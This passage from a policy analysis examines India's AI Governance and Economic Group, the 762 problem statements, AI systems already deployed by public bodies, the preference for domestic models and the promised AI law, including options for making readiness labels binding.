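As of 6 December 2026, nearly eight months after MeitY created it, the AIGEG had apparently not published any labels, a scoring method or a ten-year roadmap. News coverage described the group's creation and what officials expected it to do, but reported no meetings. The group may still have met, since MeitY did not require it to announce meetings or release minutes. MeitY also set no deadline for the labels, so the AIGEG is not formally late.

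The best account of the group's early intentions comes from the officials who spoke to Aryan in April. They expected it to direct most of the available funding to a few uses in health, farming and education, and to get measurable results within 12 to 18 months. Counting from the end of April 2026, those results would come between April and October 2027, so it is too early to judge the plan.

Funding a few uses is also different from sorting uses by readiness. A use that receives no public money has not been judged unready, and companies can keep developing it with their own money. The plan could still produce useful evidence for the labels if officials record why they chose each use and measure what it achieves, which many governments abroad failed to do with their pilots.

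### The 762 problem statements

After the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates ministries, compiled a list of candidate projects in the form of 762 "problem statements" covering 62 ministries and departments. They concern public administration, service delivery, efficiency and the needs of particular sectors. According to EconoTimes, MeitY described the list to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on 29 July but gave no timetable for choosing projects.

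Some coverage made the list sound more advanced than it was. Webindia123's *Centre has approved 58 AI Centres of Excellence* (2026) reported that the IndiaAI Mission had identified "762 AI use cases", but the list contained problem statements. A problem statement describes a need, such as directing citizens' complaints to the right office, while a use case is a particular way of meeting that need with AI. The AIGEG could not apply its four tests to the need alone, because different systems have different requirements. For example, a voice chatbot for complaints needs recordings in many languages, which a system that sorts written complaints can do without.

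If the AIGEG labelled ten cases a month, it would need more than six years to get through the 762 on the list, even if it considered none from private companies. It would have to group similar cases or let ministries label the simple ones themselves. The government has not announced that the list will go to the AIGEG, and the Cabinet Secretariat is not a member.

### What public bodies deployed anyway

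Government bodies have started using AI without waiting for labels. By August 2026, IndiaAI programmes had produced 62 prototypes and put 20 AI systems into use at public institutions, according to a government factsheet that EconoTimes cited. The factsheet did not match these prototypes and systems to the 762 problem statements. The totals do not show how well the 20 systems work or how many people rely on them.

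Some of these decisions probably needed little help from the AIGEG. By February 2026 the Ministry of Railways had awarded tenders to extend its elephant-detection system from 141 kilometres of railway to 1,122. The system addresses an obvious danger and is unlikely to displace many workers. The government department that handles complaints launched its chatbot, Samadhan Didi, on 30 May, less than seven weeks after MeitY created the AIGEG. It can respond in 22 languages, so its accuracy in the less common ones would have been worth examining under the data test.

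The Union Public Service Commission, which recruits for India's senior civil service through competitive exams, is a more difficult case. It has begun to deploy face-checking systems from two teams that entered an IndiaAI competition, according to *IndiaAI Mission Strengthens AI Driven Governance through Collaboration and Innovation*, a page on the government information portal Vikaspedia. The systems look for duplicates by comparing one photograph with many others, which can expose people who apply under more than one name.

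Preventing fraud in these exams is a good reason to use AI, and the commission can collect photographs from every candidate. But the Economic Survey 2025-26 lists facial recognition among the uses that India might restrict outright, and a false match could keep an honest candidate out of an exam. A public decision from the AIGEG could have set conditions, such as requiring a person to check every match before the commission rejected anyone. The commission may already have such a safeguard, but candidates would have more reason to trust it if they could read the rule.

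The government has also tried to improve readiness. Prasada told the Lok Sabha in July that it had approved 58 AI Centres of Excellence and 543 data and AI labs. These could help with the skills test once they are training people, but approval doesn't mean they are operating yet.

### Choosing AI by who made it

In November 2026 officials described a different way to decide which AI the state should use. The government was likely to push for Indian models in critical sectors it owns and runs, such as defence and aerospace, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). It might also ask critical state and central government departments to avoid foreign companies' most advanced models altogether. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government has approved 20 models from 12 startups.

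If the government goes ahead, it will show that it can hold back AI in its own offices without a new law. But MeitY's four tests do not include who made a model. Defence has a security reason to prefer domestic models, because a foreign supplier could cut off access or come under pressure from its own government. That reason is much weaker for a system that summarises farm reports.

A preference for Indian models would also complicate the labels. One official said some of them had up to 80% of the leading models' capacity, but the report did not explain how this was measured. Suppose a ministry wants AI to summarise legal documents, and the best foreign model makes 2 serious errors in every 100 summaries while the permitted Indian one makes 10. The ministry would need many more skilled people to catch the Indian model's errors, so the same use might merit "deploy" with the foreign model but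 only "pilot" with the Indian one, a difference that a label naming only the use would not show.

### The promised law

The AIGEG's lack of legal power would matter less if Parliament passed an AI law. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not yet need a law covering every sector, but it moved towards an AI law in the autumn of 2026. On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", according to Aryan.

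The New Indian Express reported that the paper would focus on safety and also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and training. Vaishnaw wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which combines laws with technical safeguards, and expected industry to take the main responsibility for AI's risks.

EconoTimes reported that on 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said AI's risks now warranted a law. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, also described the consultations as preparation for legislation. This time Vaishnaw promised the paper in the coming weeks. He named banking, manufacturing and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them.

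The paper was about four weeks late by 6 December, when Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. A paper on safety should take account of these models, which have improved quickly, but they will probably keep improving, so MeitY could give the same reason for a delay in any month. Because a consultation paper does not have to settle the rules, MeitY could publish its questions now and ask how the newest models should affect the answers.

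A general law would also go against the advice of Nageswaran's office, which wanted binding rules to come later and work through sector regulators. The government has good reason to move sooner on deepfakes, because they already harm people and it has some experience regulating them. It has less reason to make binding rules on job displacement, since nobody in India has yet tested a way to assess the displacement caused by an individual use of AI.

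### What a law could do for the labels

Press reports of Vaishnaw's plans do not mention the labels. Most of the topics he listed concern harm, so the law could end up closer to Europe's risk tiers and leave "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" as advice. If Parliament did want to strengthen the labels, it could choose from several measures:

| Measure | What it would achieve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
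| Require the AIGEG to publish labels, reasons and review dates | Companies, hospitals and trade unions could use or dispute them | More work for the AIGEG |
| Require companies to report large AI deployments | The AIGEG would learn how many jobs each one affects | Paperwork, and companies would have to share sensitive plans |
| Require public bodies to follow the labels | "Defer" would stop government purchases | A wrong label could delay a useful service |
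| Require private companies to follow the labels | "Defer" would stop private deployments too | A wrong label could ruin a business |

The first two measures would fix some of the mandate's worst weaknesses without stopping anyone from using AI. The government could publish labels without a new law, but a legal duty would prevent a later minister from keeping an embarrassing one secret. A reporting duty would need a law to cover private companies in every industry. Parliament could base that duty on the transparency reports and product registration that Nageswaran's office proposed.

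Making the labels binding on private companies would be a much bigger step. The law would have to define a use case, set out the tests and give companies a chance to appeal, and MeitY's memorandum does none of this. The law would also have to guard against evasion. If "defer" applied only to deployments that replaced more than 500 workers, a bank could automate 490 jobs in January and another 490 in June unless the law counted them together. Deferrals would also need an expiry date, so that a company did not have to keep waiting because the AIGEG was slow to review an old decision.

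Parliament could keep the work with sector regulators, as Nageswaran's office preferred. The AIGEG would assess the effects on jobs, and each regulator would enforce the result in its own industry. The RBI would then not have to judge the labour market in cities where banks plan to cut staff. Companies with no regulator, such as the retailer, would still need someone to supervise them.

Any of these laws would take time, because MeitY must first publish its paper, consider the responses and draft a bill. Meanwhile, the AIGEG could try a scoring method on the 20 systems that public institutions already use. It could compare each score with the system's performance to learn whether its tests distinguish uses that work from those that do not.
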